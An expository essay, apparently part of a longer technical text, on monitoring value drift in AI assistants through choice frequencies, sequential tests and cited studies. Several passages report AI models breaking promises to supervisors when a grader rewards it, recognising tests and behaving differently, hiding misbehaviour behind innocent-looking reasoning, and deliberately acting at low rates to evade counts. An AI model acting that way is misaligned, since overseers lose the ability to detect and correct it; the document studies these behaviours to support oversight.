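They also trained agents to control simulated robots. The agents could choose any action in the allowed range but often ended up choosing the extremes, and agents restricted to the extremes generally did about as well. When the task was to swing up a pole and balance it, with a penalty for large actions, the agent used extreme actions to swing the pole and very small ones to balance it. A builder who wants a proportional policy therefore has to include a suitable penalty in training and check that the system uses the middle of the range. The penalty can make learning harder, because it discourages the agent from trying large actions.

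### How much one amount reveals

Under the rule x = 1/2 + d/5, overseers can estimate d by subtracting a half from the share and multiplying by 5. Suppose the share also varies by about 6 percentage points from job to job, because prices and job sizes differ. An estimate of d from one job's share then has a standard error of 5 × 0.06 = 0.3, or a variance of 0.09.

Yes-or-no choices are much less precise. If a softmax assistant makes n choices, the observed frequency has a variance of p(1-p)/n. To convert this into a variance for d, overseers divide by the square of the slope, p(1-p)/T, and get approximately

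T² / (n × p(1-p))

At d = -2 and T = 1, p is 0.119, so each choice contributes a variance of about 9.5. Reducing that to 0.09 takes 9.5/0.09, or about 106 choices. One observed share is therefore as informative as about 100 decisions to ask or act, or half a day of the assistant's work. The equivalent is about 44 decisions at d = 0, and about 2,100 at d = -2 and T = 0.25, where bad draws are rare.

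Medical researchers lose information in a similar way when they convert a continuous measurement, such as the level of a tumour marker, into "high" or "low". According to *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, the loss is greatest with two categories.

The advantage of observing amounts depends on how much they vary for reasons other than drift. If the share varies by 20 percentage points from job to job, the standard error is 1 percentage point, and one share gives only as much information as nine or ten choices. Some variation may also affect many jobs at once. If a rise in prices changes the share on every job that week, averaging over more jobs won't remove the error, and overseers could mistake it for drift. A stochastic policy's error is more predictable because a random number generator makes the draws independent and the size of the sampling error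 is known.

An observer also can't work out the exact gap from an amount that has reached a limit. If the gap d were -4 in this example, the share would be zero, and the observer could tell only that d is -2.5 or lower.

### Where amounts are a poor choice

Some actions, such as sending an email or asking a question, can't be done partially. Engineers can sometimes make such actions gradual, for example by releasing a software change to 10% of users first, but many decisions still require a choice between acting and not acting.

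Even when an action can be divided, doing only part of it may not reduce the harm proportionally. For example, two assistants might each handle 200 jobs with equal budgets and commit 10% of the total money without approval. The proportional assistant commits 10% of the budget on every job, while the stochastic one commits the whole budget on 20 jobs and nothing on the rest. In this example, committing one whole budget causes 1 unit of harm.

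| How harm depends on the share committed | Proportional assistant | Stochastic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the share | 20 | 20 |
| With the square of the share | 2 | 20 |
| Full harm from any share above 5% | 200 | 20 |

Small amounts are much safer if harm grows faster than the amount, for example when a small loss is easy to absorb but a large one is ruinous. They are much more dangerous if harm starts at a low threshold, for example when even a small deposit commits the buyer to a whole contract.

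Small harmful actions are also easier to miss. A customer would probably complain if an assistant spent an entire budget without asking, but might not notice if it spent 10%. If people review only commitments above a certain size, an assistant can stay below that size on every job while the total grows. Overseers therefore need a limit on each job and software that adds up the amounts across jobs.

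### Whether effort can serve as the amount

Language models seldom choose a numerical amount, so overseers might look at effort instead. If a model worked harder for outcomes it favoured, the quality of its work would indicate its preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

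Each model first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people from different countries or enacting different policies, and a ranking was fitted to its choices. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for checking, so the preferences were at least consistent.

Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model wrote two versions of each piece, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which version was better without seeing the outcomes. They compared each pair in both orders, and the majority decided.

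Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 pairs. Of these, 3,865 had a winner and the rest were ties. They also ran three other comparisons to see whether the models could change the quality of their writing and whether the judges would notice. The percentages leave out ties.

| Comparison | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
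| Instruction to make a maximum effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

High-ranked outcomes made no clear difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Telling the model to try harder did in 25 of them, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement.

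Several other explanations for the lack of an effect also look unlikely. Wider gaps in the rankings did not reliably produce larger differences in quality, although the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%. Letting the models reason before writing their essays did not help. The models also had room to improve, since the effort instruction easily beat the plain prompt, but high-ranked outcomes won only 48.6% of comparisons with the plain prompt. They did not ignore the promised outcomes either, since harmful ones made their writing worse even after Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals.

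A small effect remains possible, but it would be little use to a monitor. If the true win rate were 53.6%, the top of the interval, overseers would need more than 700 comparisons with a clear winner to distinguish it from chance. That figure is for detecting the difference between the top and bottom thirds of a ranking, and early drift would probably be much smaller.

For these models and preferences, work quality is a poor measure of drift. Overseers who tracked it could miss real drift, because a model's ranking of outcomes could reverse without a noticeable change in its essays. They could also raise false alarms, because adding one line to a prompt could change the essays a great deal.

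The result doesn't rule out a proportional policy, because Zhou and Ackerman did not train the models to match their effort to their preferences. The preferences could also still do harm. Zhou and Ackerman argue that preferences measured this way are not necessarily a safety concern, because they don't motivate the models the way desires motivate people, but an agent that decides who receives money or help can do harm just by choosing badly, without working any harder. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the latest frontier models, and they acknowledge that other models or settings might produce a different result.

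Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, studied choices and performance in five unnamed frontier models. They measured each model's preferences among 72 possible donation recipients by asking which had the most positive impact on the world. In separate conversations, they asked the model how a user should divide $100,000 among 36 of these recipients. The order of the amounts closely matched the order of the preferences, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match.

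This is close to the budget share in the running example, and it suggests that a model's stated amounts can follow its preferences. However, the prompt explicitly asked for this scaling by telling the models to give more to more useful recipients. A rank correlation also shows only that the order was right, so the amounts could still have jumped sharply between two recipients that the model valued almost equally.

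All five models were also more likely to refuse to give advice about donating to recipients they liked less. Slama and colleagues then gave the models yes-or-no reading questions and told them that if they answered correctly, the user would donate the prize to a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that involved using tools, though they had too few runs to detect a small one.

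The two studies are consistent if current models express these preferences mainly when someone asks them to choose or allocate. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may push them to perform well regardless of who benefits, which would explain why performance barely changes. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) likewise found stable preferences in 20 models by having them choose between tasks and then carry them out.

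A model's persistence may measure its effort better than the quality of its work does. In an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to send bitcoin to various recipients with a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. Models tried more times for recipients they said they liked more, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Claude and Gemini tried most when they could pick the recipient, more than when they were assigned the same recipients they had picked. Persistence therefore depends on more than how much a model likes the recipient.

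*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) also reports a link between preference and effort, in five older models. The more motivated a model said it was to do a task, the more effort a judging model rated its answer as showing, with average correlations of 0.31 to 0.44. These correlations compare different tasks, such as explaining code and counting to a billion, so the nature of the task could explain both the stated motivation and the effort. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

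The model can output an amount as a number, as it did when dividing the donation, and ordinary software can then commit exactly that much, so a builder doesn't have to infer the amount from effort.

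## Checking that a model's choice frequencies follow its values

Software can draw an action at the right odds or allocate exactly the right amount of a resource, but it works from numbers that a model supplies. Overseers can infer drift from the resulting choices only if those numbers follow the model's values. Researchers have tested whether they do by asking a fixed model the same questions many times, and by retraining a model and checking whether its choices change with the training.

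### Fitting one set of values to many choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, with "A" or "B" as the only allowed answers. The outcomes came from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often each model chose each outcome. Because the list makes 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select the pairs likely to be most informative.

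To turn these frequencies into values, they fitted a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the value of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next. The value of outcome x is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. The chance that it picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) - μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

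where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed frequencies.

This formula gives an S-shaped curve much like softmax's, with the difference in means in place of the preference gap d and the square root in place of the temperature T. Unlike softmax, which uses the same temperature for all choices, it gives each outcome its own amount of noise.

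A frequency can therefore change without any change in the average values. Suppose the difference in means for acting alone is -1 and the square root is 1, so the assistant acts alone 15.9% of the time. If the square root doubles to 2, the rate rises to 30.9%, and overseers who assumed constant noise would conclude that the gap had halved. Comparing the option with several others can show whether its noise or its value has changed. If it has become noisier, its rate moves towards 50% against every option, so it loses more often to those it used to beat. If it has become more valuable, it does better against all of them.

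Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted values predicted choices more accurately in more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triplets contained a preference cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. On free-form questions, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

These results support the idea that one set of values can account for most of a capable model's stated choices. They are weaker evidence that any single frequency reflects those values. A model that always picked the first option listed would choose each outcome 50% of the time once the two orders were pooled, and so look the same as an indifferent model.

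### When one ranking is not enough

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain the remaining inconsistencies. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the more populous US city, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders under four prompt wordings.

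If a model chooses by a single ranking with the same noise on every item, and A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, then A should beat C at least 80% of the time, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. The test measures how far the third frequency falls short of the larger of the other two, averaged over all triplets. Chawla and colleagues estimated how much shortfall chance alone would produce by fitting a single ranking to the data and simulating 1,000 data sets from it. The fit let the win rate be any non-decreasing function of the difference between two items' average win rates.

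The real choices violated the condition more than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. The excess remained in separate analyses of each wording and order.

Failing this test rules out a single ranking with the same noise on every item, but the model in *Utility Engineering* allows the noise to differ. Suppose A has a mean utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. B beats C almost every time, but A beats C only 75% of the time. These choices fail the test even though they come from a single set of average values.

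A full cycle is harder to reconcile with the Thurstonian model, because in that model the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more than half of the time. Chawla and colleagues found a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

A model's choices may form cycles because it holds several rankings, each consistent in itself, and uses different ones on different occasions. Elections can produce cycles in the same way. If three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with some chance of choosing at random instead. On pairs left out of the fitting, the mixture usually predicted choices at least as well as a single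 ranking did, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

The extra rankings need not reflect values, though. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its fitted rankings and 41st in the main one, which looks like confusion about a fact. Gemma 4 31B failed the consistency test on moral dilemmas even though the fitted mixture gave it only one ranking, so something besides a mixture, perhaps uneven noise, probably caused the failure. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate several rankings from noise correlated across items.

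If a model does mix rankings, a change in the mix can change a frequency even though no preference has grown stronger. Suppose the assistant in the running example has two sets of values, a cautious set under which the gap for acting alone is -3 and a bold set under which it is 1. At T = 1, it acts alone in 4.7% of decisions made under the cautious set and 73.1% of those made under the bold set.

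| Decisions made under the bold set | Solo actions, out of 200 | Gap that overseers would infer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 | -2.0 |
| 20% | 37 | -1.5 |
| 32% | 53 | -1.0 |
| 66% | 100 | 0.0 |

These counts nearly match those of the softmax assistant on days 0, 25, 50 and 100, even though both gaps stayed fixed. The cause could be a new group of customers whose requests more often bring out the bold set. The increase in solo actions is real, and overseers would want to know about it. But restoring an earlier version of the model would not help, because the model hasn't changed.

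If the assistant keeps one set of values throughout a conversation, overseers can detect the mixture from how solo actions cluster. At the starting mix, a conversation with ten decisions would usually contain either at most one solo action or about seven. With a single gap of -2, it would rarely contain more than three.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the mixture explanation. The researchers gave five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty or fairness. The descriptions came in six levels of severity, and the models saw every pair in both orders. This made 12 sets of 21 choices for each model, or 60 sets in all. The researchers switched reasoning off and read the probability of each answer from the model's first token,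 so their figures contain no sampling error.

They compared each set with three standards.

| Standard | What it requires | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| One weak ranking | In every pair, the model picks the higher-ranked violation at least 50% of the time | 36 |
| One decisive ranking | In every pair, it does so at least 90% of the time | 8 |
| Any mixture of rankings | Drawing a complete ranking at random for each choice could produce the probabilities | 13 |

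A mixture has to satisfy several conditions, including this one for any three options:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) - P(x over z) ≤ 1

For example, if x beats y 90% of the time and y beats z 90% of the time, then x must beat z at least 80% of the time.

The low figure for mixtures of rankings matters for a drift monitor because softmax and the Thurstonian model are both such mixtures. Each draw of the noise puts the options in some order, so repeated draws produce a mixture of rankings. In 47 of the 60 sets, therefore, no fixed values with either kind of noise could have produced exactly the probabilities that the models gave, and most sets supported only a rough ranking.

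The choices looked much more orderly when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models then fitted both a weak ranking and a mixture. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

The two studies used different methods, which may explain part of the disagreement. Chawla and colleagues sampled complete answers, which reasoning models gave after reasoning. The mixture they fitted did not account for wording or order, so some of their rankings may reflect differences in these. Neither study tested a model trained to follow softmax in its decisions, and such a model might do better.

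For now, a builder should check the frequencies separately for each wording and order before combining them. It is also safer to treat a change in frequency as a sign that something has changed than as an exact measurement of the gap in values.

### When values move during training

A monitor also needs the model's choice frequencies to change when its values change. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. At many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), they asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

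The largest changes came early in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. That probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points and barely changed the neutral share. The datasets had similar leanings, as 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

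The next stage trains the model to favour one answer over another. With two standard data sets, this training usually changed the model's stances much less than the previous stage did, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances. When they built pairs of answers with opposing stances, one method, direct preference optimization, raised support on immigration by 53 points.

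Overseers who measured only the finished versions would see these changes as jumps. To see a trend, they would need to test many checkpoints near the start of each retraining. They would also need to decide whether a change in stance reflects a change in what the model favours. The WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral, refusal-like answers, so the model trained on them may have learned only a style of answering.

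Conversely, a model's choices can stay the same while the reasons for them change. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores what the model does. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues high scores behaves exactly like one that aims to do what they want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell the two apart.

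They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain behaviour and that the developers prefer the opposite. The other learned the reverse. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the difference between the two copies as the grader gap:

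grader gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader rewards it and the developers oppose it - rate when the developers prefer it and the grader rewards the opposite

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The method can set other parties against the grader too, such as users.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They began with harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints chose in the grader's favor more often, while the balance between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but the results were mixed on the other two.

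They then taught some copies of an early and a late checkpoint that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and taught other copies the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
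|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Overseers learn more from counting actions under more than one set of conditions. If they had watched only models that expected honesty to be rewarded, they would have seen promise-breaking fall from 24% to 9% and might have concluded that the models had become more honest. The results from the other condition show how much that honesty depended on the grader.

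The evidence comes from a single training run. As a side effect, both versions of the documents reduced promise-breaking in the early checkpoint well below its original level, probably because they made honesty more prominent. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases, but on three of the four evaluations, the model trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader.

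### The same drift in two settings

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tested more directly whether choice frequencies follow a change of known size. Kaplan fine-tuned models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful rather than correct. This share was the dose, with levels including 0% and 75%. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same. Each dose produced a separate model from the same starting point, so the series shows the effect of increasing the dose but doesn't track one model over time.

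The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. The other, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, has no reasoning phase. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, to test whether a model would decline resources, access or autonomy that its task didn't require. Another language model judged each answer, counting it as aligned if the tested model declined. Drift was the difference between a model's share of aligned answers and the 0% model's share. This comparison separates the effect of harmful advice from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

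To measure how much the results varied when nothing had changed, Kaplan first had every model answer every question twice. On self-interest, the two aligned rates typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and a statistical test found a difference in 2 of 40 cases, which is what chance would produce. Most of this noise came from the models' own randomness. When the judge scored the same answers again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, so asking more questions would improve precision more than finding a better judge.

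Given these figures, the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time was 3.2 points for the 75% model with reasoning on and 8.0 points for the 25% model with reasoning off. The test is more precise with reasoning on because Qwen then gives the aligned answer about 95% of the time, so its answers vary little.

The table shows the drift in self-interest, in percentage points. The last column shows a measurement from inside Qwen, as a percentage of the measurement's value at the highest dose.

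| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Internal reading of power-seeking in Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | -4.7 | not tested | 20% |
| 50% | -0.9 | -15.0 | not tested | 49% |
| 75% | -1.2 | -30.4 | -18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | -8.7 | -36.1 | -26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | -12.1 | -42.9 | -30.6 | 100% |

With reasoning on, overseers would have detected no drift up to a dose of 75%, then seen a sudden drop at 90%. With reasoning off, the same models drifted steadily, and the change was already clear at 50%. The harmful medical advice followed a similar pattern. At a dose of 75%, Qwen gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off but only 2% with reasoning on.

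The internal reading also rose gradually. Kaplan used published code to find a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes answers that show a trait from answers that don't. The reading is the distance that fine-tuning moved the model along that direction. It responds to harmful training, but also to harmless training. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone did not make the model's answers less aligned, but it shifted the reading by about twice as much as harmful content then added. Overseers who use such a reading therefore need a comparison model with the same amount of harmless training. The reading also varies randomly between training runs, and two runs on the same data differed by 16% of the full shift.

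A ceiling effect explains part of the contrast between the two settings. Reasoning raises the aligned rate of every version, and a rate near 100% responds less to a change in the underlying preference, as it does under softmax. Log-odds give a rough estimate of this effect. With reasoning off, the aligned rate fell from 87.8% at a dose of 0% to 57.4% at 75%, a change of about -1.7 in log-odds. The same change from the 96.6% measured with reasoning on would lower the rate to about 84%, a drop of 12 points, but the observed drop was 1.2 points. The ceiling could therefore account for much of the difference between the two settings, but reasoning must also have counteracted most of the learned change.

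A short piece of reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. In a separate experiment, Kaplan cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens. At a dose of 75%, the drift was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points after 256 tokens, even though the model had usually not finished reasoning by then. Replacing the reasoning with dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the drift, but less, and the evidence for any effect was weak.

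At a dose of 75%, the model's reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers, and selfish reasoning preceded an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases. So the model was not simply reaching selfish conclusions and then giving acceptable answers. Kaplan suggests two other explanations. The fine-tuning data contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also bring back the effects of the model's original safety training.

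Overseers need to record the reasoning setting for the same reason they need to record the temperature. When Kaplan increased the reasoning allowance from zero to 4,096 tokens, the aligned rate of the 0% model rose from 84.4% to 96.7%. If a company switched reasoning off to save money, its overseers could see the aligned rate fall by about 12 percentage points with no change in the model's weights.

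If an assistant normally reasons before it acts, the frequencies of its real choices could stay the same while its values drift. Overseers could also give the model similar decisions with reasoning turned off and record its answers without carrying them out. The frequencies of those answers would probably shift earlier, but they would also alert overseers to changes that might never affect what the assistant does. Those changes still matter if someone might later shorten the reasoning.

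The evidence for a gradual trend has some limits. A model that changes over months might not follow the same path as a series of separate models. The rates are averages over 180 questions, so some of the smoothness could come from different questions switching at different doses, as in the earlier example of an assistant with a wide range of gaps. Kaplan trained only one model at each dose from 90% to 99%, and readings with reasoning on could vary by up to 3 points between servers. Both models were small, and it is still unknown how fully reasoning hides drift in larger ones.

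### When frequencies stop following values

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from usual, so its answers may not represent its everyday choices. Two judging models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how test-like they were. But the most test-like questions showed no more or less drift than the others, and Kaplan found no sign that recognition had affected the results. This is reassuring about drift that arises as a side effect of training, but it doesn't cover a model that hides drift on purpose.

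Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that appeared to choose differently because they recognised a test. One described a stated grader preference as a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer. The researchers selected these examples, so the examples don't show how common the behaviour is. They tried to avoid the problem by training beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt.

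An advantage of stochastic policies is that overseers can count a model's real decisions instead of its answers to test questions. This advantage shrinks if the model can tell which decisions the overseers count. Capable models can also deliberately take an action at a chosen low rate, so a steady rate doesn't prove that the underlying preference is steady.

Developers can also break the link between a model's choice frequencies and its values by training on those frequencies. Kaplan cites a similar example from *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. They had a second model read the first one's written reasoning, and penalised the first model during training whenever the second caught it misbehaving. The first model learned to write reasoning that looked innocent, but it kept misbehaving. Anyone who judged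 it by its written reasoning would have overestimated how much its misbehaviour had decreased.

The same could happen to a count of solo actions. Suppose developers penalise the assistant by an amount k each time it acts alone during training. Under softmax, its chance of acting alone becomes

p = 1/(1 + exp(-(d - k)/T))

where d is the gap without the penalty. If d rises by 0.02 a day and the developers respond by raising k at the same rate, the assistant continues to take about 24 solo actions a day at T = 1. On day 100, d is zero, but overseers who ignore the penalty still infer a gap of -2. If the assistant then meets a situation where it expects no penalty, it acts alone half of the time.

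The training might instead reduce how much the assistant favours acting alone, which is what the developers want, but the count would be the same in both cases. Another problem is that reinforcement learning without an entropy term causes entropy collapse, which leaves few solo actions to count.

Developers can reduce solo actions without training the model on the number of solo actions it takes. If the model supplies d and software makes the random draw, developers can have the software subtract a recorded amount k from d before the draw. Overseers can then add k back when they estimate the gap.

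## Detecting a shift in the frequencies

Even when a model's choice frequencies follow its values, chance can hide a small change. At T = 1 and a gap of -2, the assistant in the running example acts alone about 24 times a day on average, but the daily count falls between 15 and 33 on about 19 days out of 20. By day 13 the expected count has risen to 30, still inside that range. Overseers therefore have to combine many decisions, and they should choose in advance which decisions to count and how large a change should raise an alarm.

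### Fixing a panel and a baseline

Overseers first choose a panel, a set of situations that they will reuse unchanged. All 200 of the assistant's daily decisions have the same gap, so its ordinary work can serve as the panel. A real assistant's gaps would vary from job to job, so its overseers could save some past situations and present them again at regular intervals, or count only real decisions of one well-defined kind.

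The order of the options is part of the situation because it can change an AI's choices. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of each pair in one set of moral choices, Grok went from ranking one kind of wrongdoing as the worst of seven to ranking it as the second least bad. Overseers should therefore use both orders in the same proportions every time they run the test.

A panel needs many situations as well as many repetitions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an example with 198 questions. Asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. By the same formula, endless repetition would reduce it only to 6.6, because the 198 questions are a sample of all the questions that matter. Using the same questions in both periods also helps, because differences in difficulty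 between questions affect both periods and partly cancel out.

Next, overseers measure a baseline, the share of solo actions when the AI still has the values they approved. The safest source is a saved copy of the approved version, which can answer the panel as often as needed without changing. If overseers used the first ten days of deployment instead, the average gap during the baseline would already be -1.89, and they would treat part of the drift as normal.

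### Comparing the unchanged model with itself

Before relying on the baseline, overseers should collect a second set of choices from the same version and test it against the first as if it came from a new version. If draws are independent and the odds are constant, the assistant's daily count has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.119 × 0.881), or 4.6. If the unchanged version's counts instead have a standard deviation of 9.2, their variance is four times as large, and overseers need about four times as many decisions to detect the same shift.

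Extra variation of this kind is common. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated identical prompts to GPT-4o mini at temperature zero, and distinct answers still made up 24% of the total. Nicholson measured wording, so the underlying choices may have varied less.

Some of the variation depends on the time of day and the day of the week. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. The average score showed no long-run trend, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the series and together moved the score by up to 14% of the full scale. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may run the model with methods that use less computation when their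 servers are busy. Whatever the cause, both periods in a comparison should cover whole weeks, or an extra weekend in one of them could look like drift.

A provider can also change how it runs a model without telling customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes across 189 hosted models, which were checked hourly for more than four months. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), Leshin, Shah and colleagues monitored Kimi K2 at several providers. Nearly every check signalled a change at one provider, but none did for the version hosted by the model's developer. When their monitor flagged a change at a third provider, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

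A self-comparison therefore has to run on the same hosting service as the deployed assistant. If overseers keep the approved version running there alongside the current one, a hosting change that affects both equally will change both counts, while drift will change only the current version's.

### How many decisions it takes

Overseers can now work out the smallest shift that they could reliably detect. Let p0 be the baseline share of solo actions and p1 the share after a change. If every decision within a period has the same odds, Miller's formula for the number of decisions needed in each period becomes

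n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p0(1-p0) + p1(1-p1)) / (p1 - p0)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The numerator contains the sampling variance of a single decision in each period. The denominator is the square of the change, so detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many decisions.

For a rise from 11.9% to 15% in the running example,

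n = 7.85 × (0.105 + 0.1275) / 0.0308² ≈ 1,900

The next table gives the number for other changes from the same baseline.

| Share of solo actions after the change | Preference gap | Decisions in each period | Days at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0% | -1.90 | 14,700 | 73 |
| 15.0% | -1.73 | 1,900 | 10 |
| 18.2% | -1.50 | 500 | 2.5 |
| 26.9% | -1.00 | 110 | 0.5 |

A ten-day window contains 2,000 decisions, slightly more than are needed to detect a rise to 15%. The assistant's gap passes -1.73, which corresponds to a 15% rate of solo actions, around day 13. The window also includes earlier days with fewer solo actions, so its average rate doesn't reach 15% until it covers days 9 to 18. The alarm can therefore come around day 18, which leaves a lead time of 82 days. At a lower temperature, the alarm would come later because solo actions are rarer at first.

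The length of the window makes little difference here, because a longer window is more precise but includes more old data, and the two effects nearly cancel. With a baseline of equal length, the alarm would come around day 19 for a seven-day window and day 18 for a fourteen-day one. Overseers can therefore use two whole weeks to avoid the problem with weekly rhythms without delaying the alarm.

Overseers should write down the smallest detectable shift before they start monitoring. With 2,000 decisions in each period, that shift is about 3 percentage points, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence against a 1-point rise. If the self-comparison showed extra variation, they should use that larger variance in the formula.

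Reading answer probabilities from the first token, as Wasson and colleagues did, would remove the sampling noise. Miller recommends this for tests in which the model doesn't reason first. When it does reason first, the probabilities depend on the reasoning it happens to produce.

### Why repeated checks need a sequential test

The formula applies to a single comparison at a time fixed in advance. If overseers repeat the test every day until it flags a shift, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten independent checks at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and a hundred have a 99% chance. Daily checks on overlapping windows aren't independent, so their chances are lower than these but still above 5%.

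Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the problem on streams of scores from a language model judge. After each new observation, Li tested whether a rolling window of recent scores differed from a baseline at the 5% significance level. Among streams without drift, the test raised a false alarm on 75% of those where the judge graded an assistant's answers and 67% of those where it graded summaries. Li also ran the test on 60 streams of each kind with a real change partway through, and it raised an alarm before the change on 16 of the answer streams and 10 of the summary streams.

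A sequential test limits false alarms no matter how often overseers check. One kind uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that behaves like the wealth of a gambler betting against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair and the gambler can't expect to make money, so large winnings are evidence of a change.

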